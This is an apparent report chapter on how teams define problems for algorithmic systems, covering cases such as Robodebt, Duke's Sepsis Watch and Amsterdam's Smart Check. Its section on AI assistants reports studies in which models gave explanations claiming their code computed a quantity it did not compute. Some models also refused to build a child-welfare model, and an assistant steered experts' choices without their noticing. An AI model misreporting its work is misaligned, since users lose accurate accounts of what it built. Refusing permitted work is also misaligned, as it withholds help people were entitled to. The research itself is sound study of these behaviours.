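The European assessments cannot provide evidence until organisations start doing them, but their design gives some grounds for concern. None of the six items covers whether the system calculates the quantity the law specifies. The EU's AI Office must also produce a questionnaire, including an automated tool, and organisations may reuse parts of the data protection assessments they already carry out. Both measures will save time but also make it easier to complete the form without looking at the calculation. The Dutch tender for job-matching software was similarly thorough on privacy but not on the quality of matches.

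However, the record is biased towards failures. If a legal statement stopped a similar scheme in another department, nobody would hold an inquiry into it. Written warnings had some value in Australia even though officials ignored them, because investigators could later compare what officials knew with what they told others. The prospect of such an investigation may make future officials more careful.

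These duties probably help most where a team is honest but has not thought to ask a question, and least where senior people have already decided on the answer. In either case, an agency can make a false statement harder to write by attaching the wording of the law, the exact formula, and the result for someone who worked half the year.

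## Getting experts from several fields to agree on a definition

Lawyers, benefits staff and welfare groups each knew something about Robodebt that should have stopped it. In most of the other cases, too, the people writing the definition could have consulted someone able to spot the error. That person usually worked in a different profession, and often nobody asked them.

The table matches common errors with the people most likely to notice them.

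| Error | Who would probably notice | When to ask | Could one analyst find it by reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can act on the output | Caseworker or other front-line user | Stating the purpose | No, it depends on how the office works |
| The system puts an unjustified burden on people | The people affected | Stating the purpose | Partly, from complaints and court cases |
| People change their behaviour and cancel the benefit | Economist, or someone who does the job | Mapping the causes | Partly |
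| High risk is mistaken for high benefit | Economist or statistician | Deciding whether to predict | Yes |
| The proxy understates the needs of people who get less care | Clinician, health services researcher or patient | Choosing the target | Yes |
| Good treatment makes a dangerous illness look safe | Clinician | Examining the data | Yes, if the treatment is standard |
| Staff had unrecorded reasons for past decisions | Caseworker | Examining the data | No |
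| Training cases differ from the cases the system will handle | Statistician | Examining the data | Yes |
| The calculation differs from the legal rule | Lawyer | Before writing the specification | Yes |

### Could one well-read analyst do the job?

About half of these errors contradict published material. A diligent analyst could have found the research on unequal health spending, or the fortnightly income rule in Australia's Social Security Act. Reading also takes little time and saves the experts from explaining basics.

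An analyst has to suspect a problem before looking it up. Someone who has never worked in a hospital has little reason to search for how doctors treat pneumonia patients with asthma, but a chest physician might think of it unprompted. Some knowledge isn't written down, such as what a call worker hears in a caller's voice. An analyst can also report what benefit claimants have said but cannot agree to anything on their behalf.

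Reading can therefore reduce the number of experts a project needs, but the project will still need some. They should be there from the first meeting, because a team settles the project's purpose before it chooses a target. An expert who joins later can suggest a better target but will find it much harder to change the purpose.

### What happened in mixed teams

*The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes how clinicians changed the purpose of a sepsis project at Duke University's hospital in North Carolina. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can lead to organ failure. The hospital already had a warning system, but it fired more than 100 times a day for some patients, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. A data scientist asked to improve the system would probably have built a more accurate warning.

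The clinicians thought most failures happened after someone had detected sepsis. A federal quality measure then gives staff six hours to complete dozens of steps, and they were not completing them. One doctor urged the team to "think beyond detection". Most of the new software, Sepsis Watch, therefore tracks whether patients are getting each part of their treatment. The clinicians also proposed that a specialist nurse check the warnings and phone the doctor, so that doctors would not face more pop-ups.

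The team included nurses, doctors from several specialties, statisticians, data engineers and interface designers. They spent the first 12 months assembling the group, preparing data to understand the problem and starting to design the workflow. Local records showed that over 40% of sepsis cases arose in the emergency department, so they began there.

Sendak and colleagues were describing their own project, and a trial of its effect on patients was still under way. Liu and colleagues later listed Sepsis Watch among the systems that had increased treatment. They contrast such systems with the widely used Epic Sepsis Model, which in one outside test missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. The two systems differ in many ways, so the contrast is weak evidence of the value of a mixed team.

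*Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a broader study, found that few organisations work as Duke did. It drew on interviews with 45 people at 28 organisations that were building products with machine learning. Thirteen of the organisations built the model first and designed a product around it later. Their data scientists might get only some data and an instruction to predict something accurately. Another 13 started from a product but often failed to translate its requirements into requirements for the model. In one case, the modellers did not know where the product would be used, so they couldn't decide which data were relevant.

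The remaining two organisations developed the model and the product in parallel and reported fewer problems, because data scientists could reject unrealistic requirements early, but two organisations are too few to prove much. The interviewees also included only two domain experts and no clients, so the study mostly reflects the builders' view.

In *When the Machine Meets the Expert*, van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman followed developers for two years as they built a hiring system for a large international organisation. The developers first wanted to get recruitment experts "out the loop" and use data to determine who should be hired. They went back and forth between excluding and including the experts' knowledge, and ended up combining it with the data-driven approach. Working with the technology made both the developers and the experts reflect on how they reached their conclusions.

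In *Hiring Algorithms* (2019), the same three researchers describe a multinational company that shows why expert judgement is hard to remove. The company received more than 10,000 applications a year for 100 trainee places. Its new software scored candidates by how closely their results in computer games matched those of 40 top-performing employees. But the company had identified those 40 by their appraisal scores. If appraisals reflect managers' opinions, as they usually do, the software had learned from the same kind of judgement it was supposed to improve on.

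None of these studies compared mixed teams with single-profession teams on the same problem, so none can show that mixed teams define problems better. The controlled comparisons of group model building come closest, and they found no clear gain in the quality of decisions. A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give 40 teams of data scientists the same brief with several planted errors, add a caseworker and a lawyer to half of the teams, and count the errors each team finds. Without such a test, the case for mixed teams rests on examples and on the reasoning behind the table.

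### How cooperation fails

People can use the same word for different things without noticing. At the multinational company, the recruiters and managers initially agreed that fairness meant keeping personal bias out of hiring. Disagreements appeared once the software was running, when recruiters departed from the fixed cut-off for rejecting candidates and managers overruled the software's assessments. Candidates complained that it was inaccurate and gave them too little chance to perform. The data scientists, who valued consistency, blamed the others for using it incorrectly.

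Technical terms cause similar trouble. In a talk, *Interdisciplinary aspects of designing and implementing algorithmic decision making in societal processes*, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig discussed an algorithm for predicting reoffending that ranked 72 out of 100 pairs of offenders correctly. A judge might assume that about 72% of the people it labels high-risk will reoffend. But suppose two people in a group of ten will reoffend, and the algorithm ranks them third and fourth. Each of them ranks above six of the eight who won't, so 12 of the 16 pairs (75%) are in the right order. Yet if the judge detains the top two, neither is a person who would have reoffended.

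*An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software* (2023) recommends writing documents in terms that everyone involved understands. A glossary alone may not be enough, because people can accept a definition and still apply it differently. It helps to have everyone apply each important term to the same few cases, such as a student who transfers and one who takes sick leave.

Experts also know things they can't easily put into words. *Who and What Drives Algorithm Development*, a study of a start-up company, describes a product developer asking a radiologist how he recognised the spiky edge of a nodule. The radiologist said he compared it with others he had seen, which took years of experience. The developer then told the team that software could detect nodules by their edges and get "the same diagnostics from imaging". That may be true, but the radiologist's memory of earlier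 patients may also include their ages, symptoms and outcomes. It is more useful to show experts two similar cases that they would judge differently and ask why, much as the veterinary team refined its label by going through clinical notes.

Deference to technical staff is harder to spot because it can look like respect for everyone's expertise. *Disciplining Deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024) criticises a common division of labour in which computer scientists work out how much accuracy a fairer model would lose, and ethicists and policymakers then decide whether to accept that loss. This arrangement treats the model's accuracy as if it were the accuracy of the decisions, and it gives ethicists no chance to question the target. When the target is poor, giving up some accuracy can make the decisions both fairer and better. In the health-cost study, for example, the model trained on illnesses was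 worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones.

Technical staff can lack influence too. One data scientist told Nahar and colleagues that the product team had chosen the type of data, adding, "I had no say on that." Another had to explain to a project manager that they couldn't promise a system with no false positives.

Many teams bring in domain experts only after settling on the target, to label data or explain a column. Even then, the experts may have little time. One interviewee wanted a week or two with somebody who understood the data, because without constant contact "you misinterpreted some things and you build on it".

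### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam consulted widely on a welfare algorithm but still abandoned it, as Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes. City caseworkers review every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong.

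In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, which would take over the caseworkers' first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the investigations. It estimated that this would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection. The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy". The model used 15 facts, including applicants' assets and any earlier benefits.

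The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and their advocates, did not approve it. City staff first presented the plan to the council in late 2021, about two years after the design work began. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, staff explained the algorithm's purpose, data, variables and bias tests, and how it would change caseworkers' jobs.

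In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It had three main objections:

- Variables such as year of birth were discriminatory, because they treated a person's age as a sign of fraud.
- Only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data in this way was disproportionate.
- The city was using algorithms on its citizens without enough transparency or democratic control.

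The developers removed age and some other variables, took more care over personal data, and continued. They acted on the objections they could address by changing the model. But the council's main objection was that the city shouldn't build the model at all, and the council had no power to enforce that view.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed and thought there was "too much emotion" in the group. But its members also saw the problem differently. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member, and other advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, constant paperwork and officials' distrust of claimants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. That project could have used similar skills, and the council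 might have supported it.

Amsterdam carefully tested its welfare fraud model and also tested its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results.

| Who did the screening | Who was more likely to be wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch citizens |
| First model, in a test | Men and people without Dutch citizenship |
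| Corrected model, in a test | Men (the gap by nationality had almost gone) |
| Corrected model, in the 2023 pilot | Women and Dutch citizens |

To correct the first model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to the others. Among applications that had not deserved investigation, they did the opposite. The reweighting worked in the test but made the model less fair to parents, a group the city had not checked.

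In the pilot, the model screened nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and those people were about as likely to have made errors as the ones the caseworkers flagged. Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a cut-off that was too low. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The city could have raised the cut-off, but the reversal of the bias had no such simple explanation.

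Openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account. It reports that the city's final evaluation found that the model seemed to do better than the old method and had fewer false positives, while the bias test was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports is probably the better guide to performance because it designed its own tests, although the city ran them and supplied the totals. Lighthouse Reports also says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot. If so, the city had nothing to compare the model with over the same months.

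The responsible alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project in November 2023, after it had cost about €535,000. The city went back to its caseworkers, who had biases of their own. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision".

The Participation Council's objection about proportionality would have been just as strong if the model had worked, and the Council did not predict that the bias would reverse, so the failed pilot did not prove it right. A statistician could have warned that the training cases did not resemble ordinary applications, but could not have said whether claimants would accept the system. The city needed advice from both statisticians and claimants, and it needed the claimants' advice in 2019, when it could still have chosen another project.

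### Same data, different answers

Experts from a single field can also disagree widely, even when they analyze the same data. In a project published in 2018, 29 research teams investigated whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Their estimates ranged from 10% lower odds of a red card to 190% higher, with a median of 31% higher. Many readers concluded that social science results depend on who does the analysis.

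In 2021 two sociologists in Munich argued that the teams had disagreed mainly because the question was unclear. They found at least four versions of it in the teams' reports:

- Do players with dark skin get more red cards on average?
- Do referees treat them differently from otherwise similar players?
- Which facts best explain who gets a red card?
- Is there anything unexpected in the data?

Each version calls for a different analysis. The first needs no adjustment for other facts about the players, but the second must adjust for factors such as position. Someone trying to explain red cards might also include goals scored, but that would distort an estimate of discrimination, because players who are sent off miss the rest of the game and the next one, and so have fewer chances to score.

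The sociologists then ran hundreds of reasonable analyses of only the question about discrimination. The results varied much less than the 29 teams' had. This is good evidence that an unclear question caused much of the disagreement, but it isn't proof. The sociologists could not sort the original teams by question, because most reports did not state one clearly, and a computer working through the options may produce less varied results than 29 groups of people.

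A clear question does not remove all disagreement. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Auer and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams the same hypothesis and reported "a hidden universe of uncertainty". The largest recent project, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), covered 100 published studies. For each study, at least five analysts independently tested one claim using the original data. Of their 504 analyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite.

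The size of the effect varied more. Only 34% of the new estimates were very close to the original (44% for experiments and 28% for observational studies). Most welfare and school records are observational. Analysts who considered themselves more expert were no more likely to match the original result, so hiring a better statistician may not solve the problem. An ambiguous question is only one of five sources of variation the paper lists. The others are differences in how analysts measure concepts, prepare data and choose models, along with undetected mistakes.

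Ambiguity is probably the easiest of the five to fix. Before anyone opens the data, each member of a team can write one sentence on what the algorithm should compute, for whom and under what conditions. If the sentences differ, the team has found a disagreement that might otherwise have appeared months later as conflicting results.

### Disputes of fact, meaning and value

Once the team has identified a disagreement, it has to work out what kind it is, because evidence can settle only some kinds. The team can ask whether people would still disagree if they accepted all the same numbers. If they wouldn't, the dispute is about facts, but if they would, they may be using a word differently or want different things.

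| Dispute | Example from Amsterdam | How to handle it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Are caseworkers biased? | Agree in advance what evidence would decide it, then collect it |
| Meaning | What makes an application "investigation-worthy"? | Have several people label the same cases, compare the labels and rewrite the rule |
| Value | Is profiling every applicant justified if 3% commit fraud? | Let someone with the authority to decide do so openly, and record the objections |

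When a label is rare, two people can agree on most cases by chance. Suppose two caseworkers each mark 7% of applications as worth investigating, entirely at random. They will both mark 0.07 × 0.07 of the applications and both leave 0.93 × 0.93 unmarked, so they will agree on 87% of them. A team that reported 87% agreement might think its label was reliable even though the marks were random. The cases worth discussing are those that at least one person marked.

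Amsterdam's choice of a fairness measure shows how a dispute about values can look technical. Lighthouse Reports published the following results for the first model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
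| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest that the model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests that it was unfair to Dutch applicants. All four rows are correct, but they can support opposite conclusions because the groups had different shares of applications that counted as worth investigating. Judging by the figures, the share was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for the others. When these shares differ, reducing the gap between groups on one measure tends to widen it on another.

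The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. That choice is reasonable, but a statistician has no special authority to make it. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, complained that questions such as "What is bias?" are political and that nobody can "put [them] into a checkbox".

The gap in the table between 47% and 60% could also partly reflect how past investigators treated the two groups. They decided which applications counted as investigation-worthy, and the city admitted that this label was open to interpretation. The city could have checked by having people relabel a sample of old cases without seeing the applicant's nationality. It would make sense to check this factual question before arguing about values, since the result might change what people disagree about.

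### The case against large groups

Consulting more people takes time, and people may suffer during the delay. Duke went without the new sepsis tool during its first year of preparation, and the hospital also created a full-time post for someone to work with clinicians and other departments. But the earlier warning system had not improved patients' outcomes, so quickly replacing it with a similar one might have saved nobody. Excluding front-line staff can also waste the whole investment because, as Liu and colleagues point out, those who disagree with a system's goals may ignore it.

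A more worrying objection is that experts are often wrong. When sepsis specialists from across the US reviewed the same patients, they often disagreed about who had sepsis. In a pilot at the multinational company, assessors favoured extraverts, although the top performers were less extraverted than the average employee. In Amsterdam, a data protection officer, a commission and a consulting firm all approved a project that then failed. Combining several mistaken opinions may only make a group more confident in them.

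A team protects itself best by asking experts mainly to point out possible errors, which somebody then checks. The Duke team did this when it compared clinicians' beliefs about sepsis with local records, and it had clinicians review past patients' charts before choosing a cut-off. Checking a false alarm takes an afternoon, while a missed error can last for years. Approval deserves less weight than an objection, because a reviewer who approves a plan may have looked at only one part of it. Amsterdam's data protection officer, for instance, was not the obvious person to notice that the training cases were unusual.

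Groups can also block everything, since almost any public system will offend someone. A council with a veto might have kept Amsterdam's caseworkers and their biases in place indefinitely. A middle course is to let representatives of the affected people demand that an elected body decide publicly, with written reasons, before development starts. Amsterdam's city council members debated Smart Check only after most of the money had been spent.

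The size of the group should depend on what is at stake. For the college's dropout algorithm, an adviser, a registrar, a finance officer, a statistician and two students could meet for two hours. They would need 12 person-hours to decide how the advisers should use 150 meetings.

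## Using AI assistants to define the problem

Programmers used to need some definition of the problem before writing any code, so somebody had to write one, and others could object to it. Analysts can now skip that step because AI assistants built on large language models can turn a one-sentence request and a spreadsheet into a working predictor within minutes, filling in whatever the request leaves out.

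Suppose an analyst at the college uploads the records from the first year of adviser meetings and asks for a model that predicts who will leave, to help choose whom to invite next. The analyst doesn't mention transfers, part-time students or the students who had a meeting, but the code has to handle all of them. One line determines whether the model is trained on the students who had a meeting. `train = records` uses everyone, while `train = records[records.met_adviser == 0]` uses only students who had no meeting.

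Suppose attendance was falling for 200 students. Advisers met 150 of them, and 30 of those students left. Of the 50 they did not meet, 20 left. The first line of code gives these students a risk of 25%, and the second gives 40%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the advisers need the 40% figure. Both lines run without errors, so an analyst who looks only at the output would not know there had been a choice.

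### Eleven models and 9,240 responses

Zhang and Coston measured how often AI models make this choice correctly. They tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, six in August 2026 and five newer ones in September. Each request described a dataset and its columns, showed ten sample rows, and asked for Python code to predict new reports about a child, a patient's health costs or a jobseeker's earnings. Some people in each dataset had received an intervention (an investigation, a care programme or job training), and the staff needed to know what would happen without it.

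The basic request contained no further guidance, but six other versions did. The lightest version added a few plain sentences, for child welfare explaining that the agency wants to investigate high-risk cases, an investigation may protect the child and so change later outcomes, and staff will see the score before they decide. The fullest version included the target in symbols, the assumption behind it, and an instruction to train only on cases without the intervention.

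The researchers sent each version to each model 30 times for each of four datasets, two of them about child welfare. The table shows the share of responses whose code targeted the right quantity for child welfare, healthcare and employment, in that order. It omits the second child-welfare dataset, which the researchers report separately.

| What the request added | Six older models | Five newer models |
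|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0%, 0%, 20% | 23%, 2%, 78% |
| A plain description of the setting | 51%, 57%, 51% | 100%, 99%, 99% |
| The same, with a brief mention of the target | 56%, 67%, 79% | 99%, 99%, 100% |
| The same, with the target spelled out | 68%, 72%, 78% | 100%, 99%, 100% |
| The target in symbols and the assumption | 93%, 96%, 99% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| The training instruction and the reason for it | 99%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
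| Symbols, assumption and instruction | 99%, 100%, 99% | 100%, 100%, 100% |

The results in the first row vary too much between models to support a general conclusion about AI. In child welfare, Claude Opus 5.5 was right in 24 of 30 responses and Claude Fable 5.1 in 7 of 30, while the other three newer models were right in 3 of 90 combined. The employment records come from a job-training study that textbooks on causal inference have used for decades. Zhang and Coston renamed the columns and slightly altered the numbers, but some responses still named the source of a dataset. An agency's own records will not be in any textbook, so the 78% probably overstates how well an assistant would handle them.

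The 2% for healthcare, on the other hand, sounds worse than it is. Only 0.9% of those patients had been in the care programme. If the programme saved $5,000 per participant, leaving out the participants would change the average prediction by about $45, though the error could be larger for the sickest patients, who are more likely to enrol. The study scored the procedure and not the size of the error. In the child-welfare data about half the families had an investigation, and investigations cut the risk of a new report from 30% to 10%, so the mistake there would be serious. (The researchers made that effect twice as large as their estimate for the real county.)

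The jump from the first row to the second is the most useful result for anyone who writes such requests. With the newer models, the plain description produced the right procedure in 448 of 450 responses. But to write that description, an analyst has to tell the assistant that investigations may change outcomes and that the code may use the screening decision for training but not for prediction, which is most of the solution. Analysts who haven't already noticed the problem can't write that and will send something closer to the basic request.

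A caseworker could have supplied the missing sentence without knowing any statistics, but the analyst still has to ask for it. "Families we investigate get counselling and home visits, and that often helps" is ordinary knowledge in a child-protection office.

### Explanations that do not match the code

Many responses described the problem but did not fix it in the code. Among the newer models' responses to the basic request, this happened in 57% of the child-welfare cases, 40% of the healthcare cases and 14% of the employment cases. One explanation of an earnings model included the sentence "It does not estimate earnings without training", although the staff needed that estimate.

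An honest warning like this helps users who read it. Of the 86 child-welfare responses in this group, 63 included a warning that the code did not estimate what the risk would be without an investigation. The other 23 described the difficulty without this warning. A user who skims the explanation, sees that it discusses the effect of investigations, and runs the code might reasonably assume that the code accounts for that effect.

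*Target substitution* occurs when the code computes a different quantity from the one the user needs. It is harder to notice when the accompanying explanation says the code computes the right one. One request defined high risk as a high risk of a new report if nobody investigated. The code trained on all families, investigated or not, but the explanation described the output as the "predicted risk of re-referral if a case were not screened in". Zhang and Coston classed 8.1% of the older models' responses to the three plain-language versions of the request as misleading in this way, compared with 3.8% for the basic request. Guidance may have made false claims more common by giving the models a target to repeat. The newer models made such claims in only 2 of 1,350 responses to the plain-language versions.

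A user who gives a direct instruction may get correct code without being told what it assumes. When the request told the newer models to train only on cases without the intervention, all of them did, but only 21% of the responses mentioned even one of the assumptions that make this procedure valid, compared with 2.4% for the older models. Most responses therefore didn't warn that the procedure fails if, for example, call workers acted on something they never recorded.

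Forty-four of the older models' responses, nearly all from one OpenAI model, were refusals to build a child-welfare model because of concerns about ranking individual children and families. None of the newer models' responses were refusals, so a team can't count on an assistant's response to address whether the system should exist.

The test has several limits. Each request was a single message, but real users ask follow-up questions and often let the assistant explore the full dataset. Nobody ran the code, and no agency used it. The child-welfare and healthcare records were synthetic. The study covers only one kind of error, so a healthcare response could get full marks and still use cost as a proxy for need.

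### The pull of a high score

AI tools also let teams try many targets quickly. This could improve the definition, because teams often settle for the first target that works when each attempt takes weeks. It could also give them more chances to find a target that is easy to predict but doesn't reflect the problem they want to solve. *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* (Guo, Gotz and Wang, 2026) tested which of these happens.

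The 48 participants were university students who had completed at least one course or tutorial in machine learning. Each worked with a survey of students during the COVID-19 pandemic and had to choose a target for a model that would identify students whose academic performance had suffered. In a second task, the model had to identify students whose mental health had suffered. The survey offered ten yes-or-no answers for each task, such as whether a student felt worried about mental health. Participants could use one answer or join two with "or", which gave 10 + 45 = 55 possible targets. The software trained a model for any target they picked and reported the model's *sensitivity*, the share of students with the label whom the model identified.

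If a target applies to nearly every student, a model can reach almost 100% sensitivity by flagging everyone, so high sensitivity alone is a poor reason to choose a target.

The software came in four versions, and each participant used two of them:

- *Baseline* made no recommendations.
- *Relevance First* ranked targets by how closely their wording matched the goal, as scored by a language model.
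- *Performance First* ranked them by sensitivity.
- *Pareto Front* put at the top the targets that no other target beat on both relevance and sensitivity, and displayed both scores.

The table compares the participants' final choices of target. The numbers are Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread among participants. A value of 0.8 is conventionally considered large.

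| Comparison | Relevance of chosen target | Sensitivity of model |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance First against Baseline | +1.14 | Lower (no g reported) |
| Pareto Front against Baseline | +1.16 | −0.84 |
| Relevance First against Performance First | +1.33 | −0.84 |
| Pareto Front against Performance First | +1.34 | −1.13 |

People chose easily predicted targets when the software recommended them, but people who received no recommendations did much the same. Those without recommendations typically started with relevant targets, then moved towards more predictable ones as they saw the scores. Guo and colleagues call this *performance bias*. Guerdan and colleagues found signs of the same habit in interviews with data scientists, but this experiment shows it under controlled conditions.

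Showing a relevance score reduced the bias, probably because it gave participants a second number to watch. They did not seem to notice the difference, since with either version they rated their final choice as "moderately relevant" and reported giving the two criteria about equal weight.

Because the researchers measured success with the same relevance score that two of the versions displayed, they repeated the analysis with a score built from the participants' own judgements. They found the same pattern. The language model also agreed with students about as closely as students agreed with one another.

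A more serious weakness is that the score only compares wording. "Health costs" and "health needs" are worded similarly, so the target of the health-cost algorithm might well have scored highly. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the score can miss causal relationships, and that experienced professionals may be less drawn to a high sensitivity than students are. They also picked survey answers that forced a trade-off between relevance and ease of prediction. If the most relevant target in a dataset were also easy to predict, users would have no such reason to drift towards a less relevant one.

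A more relevant target isn't always the better choice, either. A warning of sepsis twelve hours ahead is more relevant than one six hours ahead, but if the earlier warning is mostly wrong, doctors are better off with the later one. With Pareto Front, people can at least see what they are giving up. Participants also took less time with it (286 seconds on average, against 402 with Baseline), though that difference could be chance, and they looked at fewer distinct targets (8.5, against 14.8).

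### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Professionals with stronger views might resist an assistant that steers them towards a particular definition. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the assistant writes the code and gives advice while the expert decides what to measure. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (2026), tested that assumption in a randomised trial with 50 specialists in causal inference.

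The participants used Anthropic's coding assistant to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end it. On the way they had to make four choices that belong to a problem definition. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options:

- measure crop yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs
- compare farms by adjusting for their differences, or by how much each group changed over time
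- assess all member farms, or only those enrolled in the programme
- count every farm equally, or in proportion to its production

Both options in each choice were defensible. For every participant and every choice, a coin flip secretly decided which option the assistant would favour. The assistant had hidden instructions to argue honestly and to back down if the data clearly supported the other option.

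Participants chose the option the assistant favoured 86% of the time; 50% would have meant it had no influence. They were therefore 72 percentage points more likely to pick an option when the assistant favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. Zhang and Coston report 92% for the outcome measure alone.

These choices can decide the result. Suppose, in an invented version of the cooperative, that the programme raises productivity by 6% on 90 small farms and does nothing for 10 large ones that each produce ten times as much. The average gain is 5.4% if every farm counts equally, but 2.8% if farms are weighted by production. The board in the trial wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%, so the first figure would justify expanding the programme and the second would not. The cooperative's members should decide whether a small farm counts as much as a large one, because statistical expertise cannot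 settle that question.

The assistant's direct influence on the final recommendation was less clear, at 17 points (p = 0.069). But in an exploratory analysis, the randomly assigned preferences on the earlier choices predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The assistant seems to have affected the recommendations mainly by influencing how the problem was defined.

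Following advice between two reasonable options is not a mistake, and someone with no strong view loses little by accepting a good argument. But indifference can't fully explain the effect, because participants who had already taken a side were 53 points more likely to switch when the assistant disagreed with them than when it agreed. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the effect.

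A reviewer would not have detected the assistant's influence from the participants' written justifications. Although 77% of participants repeated the assistant's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, only 15% mentioned the assistant anywhere. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the assistant's. Asking people how they reached a definition reveals little about what influenced it, as was also the case with the students who rated every target moderately relevant.

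The trial was small, the cooperative was fictional, and the participants were methods experts who had no farmers to consult. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. An effect of 72 points is too large for the late registration to explain. A persuasive senior colleague might influence one team to a similar degree, but a popular assistant advises thousands of teams.

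The same trial also provides the best argument for using an assistant anyway. IT之家 reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious errors in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI. A team can keep most of the benefit by making the four or five choices that define the problem before it opens the assistant.

### Whether assistants have leanings of their own

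The coin flip gave each assistant an artificial preference. In normal use, any preference would come from the model's training or the wording of the request, and studies differ on how strong such preferences are.

*Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) measured what AI agents believed about several topics, then gave them identical numbers under different descriptions. The agents' results shifted in the direction of their beliefs. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents given different personas explored different sets of analyses, then tended to choose a final one that suited their persona.

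*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) found that adding an anti-immigration belief to the prompt moved two coding agents' average estimates by only about a thousandth of a standard deviation. Human researchers who oppose immigration, by contrast, tend to reach estimates that fit their views. The agents made some individual choices differently, but not in the direction that human researchers did.

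These results don't necessarily conflict, because the topics and instructions differ, and asking an assistant to act as a persona may influence it more than telling it about a belief. A user can easily avoid the issue by leaving the hoped-for answer out of the request, for example by asking the assistant to "estimate whether our meetings work" instead of "build a model that shows our meetings work."

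Shared leanings could instead hide the fact that a question is unclear. The disagreement among the 29 red-card teams was a sign that their question was unclear. If all 29 had used one assistant with one default, they might have agreed even though the question was just as unclear. IT之家 reports that the trial's researchers warn of such a false consensus.

### Help with mapping causes

An assistant may be more useful earlier, when a group is still working out what the problem is. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) propose using one in *participatory modelling*, a broader term for methods such as group model building. Translating participants' descriptions into variables and equations is slow, and their procedure divides it into four steps. The assistant extracts the main components from a plain-language description, suggests other perspectives on the problem, combines everything into one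 model and writes that model in Python. People check and correct each result before the next step.

The researchers tried this with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant on two hypothetical problems: how much pollution a town should release into a lake, and how a wind-power company should bid in an electricity market. ChatGPT produced acceptable models for both after a few rounds of correction. This evidence is encouraging but modest, because the lake problem is a standard exercise with published code, which ChatGPT may have seen in training. The researchers also wrote the problem descriptions themselves, and these were more complete and better organised than what a room of residents provides.

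Pei and colleagues intend the procedure as preparation for the usual work with stakeholders, which seems the right use for it. An assistant draws on far more text than any analyst has read, so it can suggest that money, illness and night shifts all cause students to leave. But it can't take into account that this college withdraws bursaries when marks fall unless someone mentions it. People may also accept a neat draft without discussing it. If 50 specialists rarely departed from an assistant's preference in their own field, a group of students may not cross much out. A facilitator can reduce that risk by having the students write down the causes they can think of before showing them the assistant's list.

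### What to supply and what to check

Sosa and Betancourt argue that more computing power reduces errors of calculation and search, but cannot by itself define the target, justify an untestable assumption or determine which consequences matter. They expect that future systems may help with every part of the work, and their argument does not depend on any weakness of present AI. Their point is partly about authority, because even if an assistant proposed a sensible way to weigh a wasted meeting against a missed student, the college would still have to accept it and answer for it.

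Zhang and Coston recommend that users state the target, the role of each variable, the effect of past decisions and the records to train on, and then compare these with the code. Nobody has yet tested whether these recommendations improve real projects. The table applies the guidelines to the college, with additions for predictors and errors.

| What the request should state | The college's version | What to look for in the code |
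|---|---|---|
| The quantity wanted | The chance of leaving without a degree if no adviser meets the student | Which column it predicts, and how it labels transfers and sick leave |
| The decision and its date | Advisers choose 150 students in week six | Whether every predictor exists by week six |
| How past decisions affected the records | Some students had meetings last year, which may have kept them enrolled | Which students it trains on and how it weights them |
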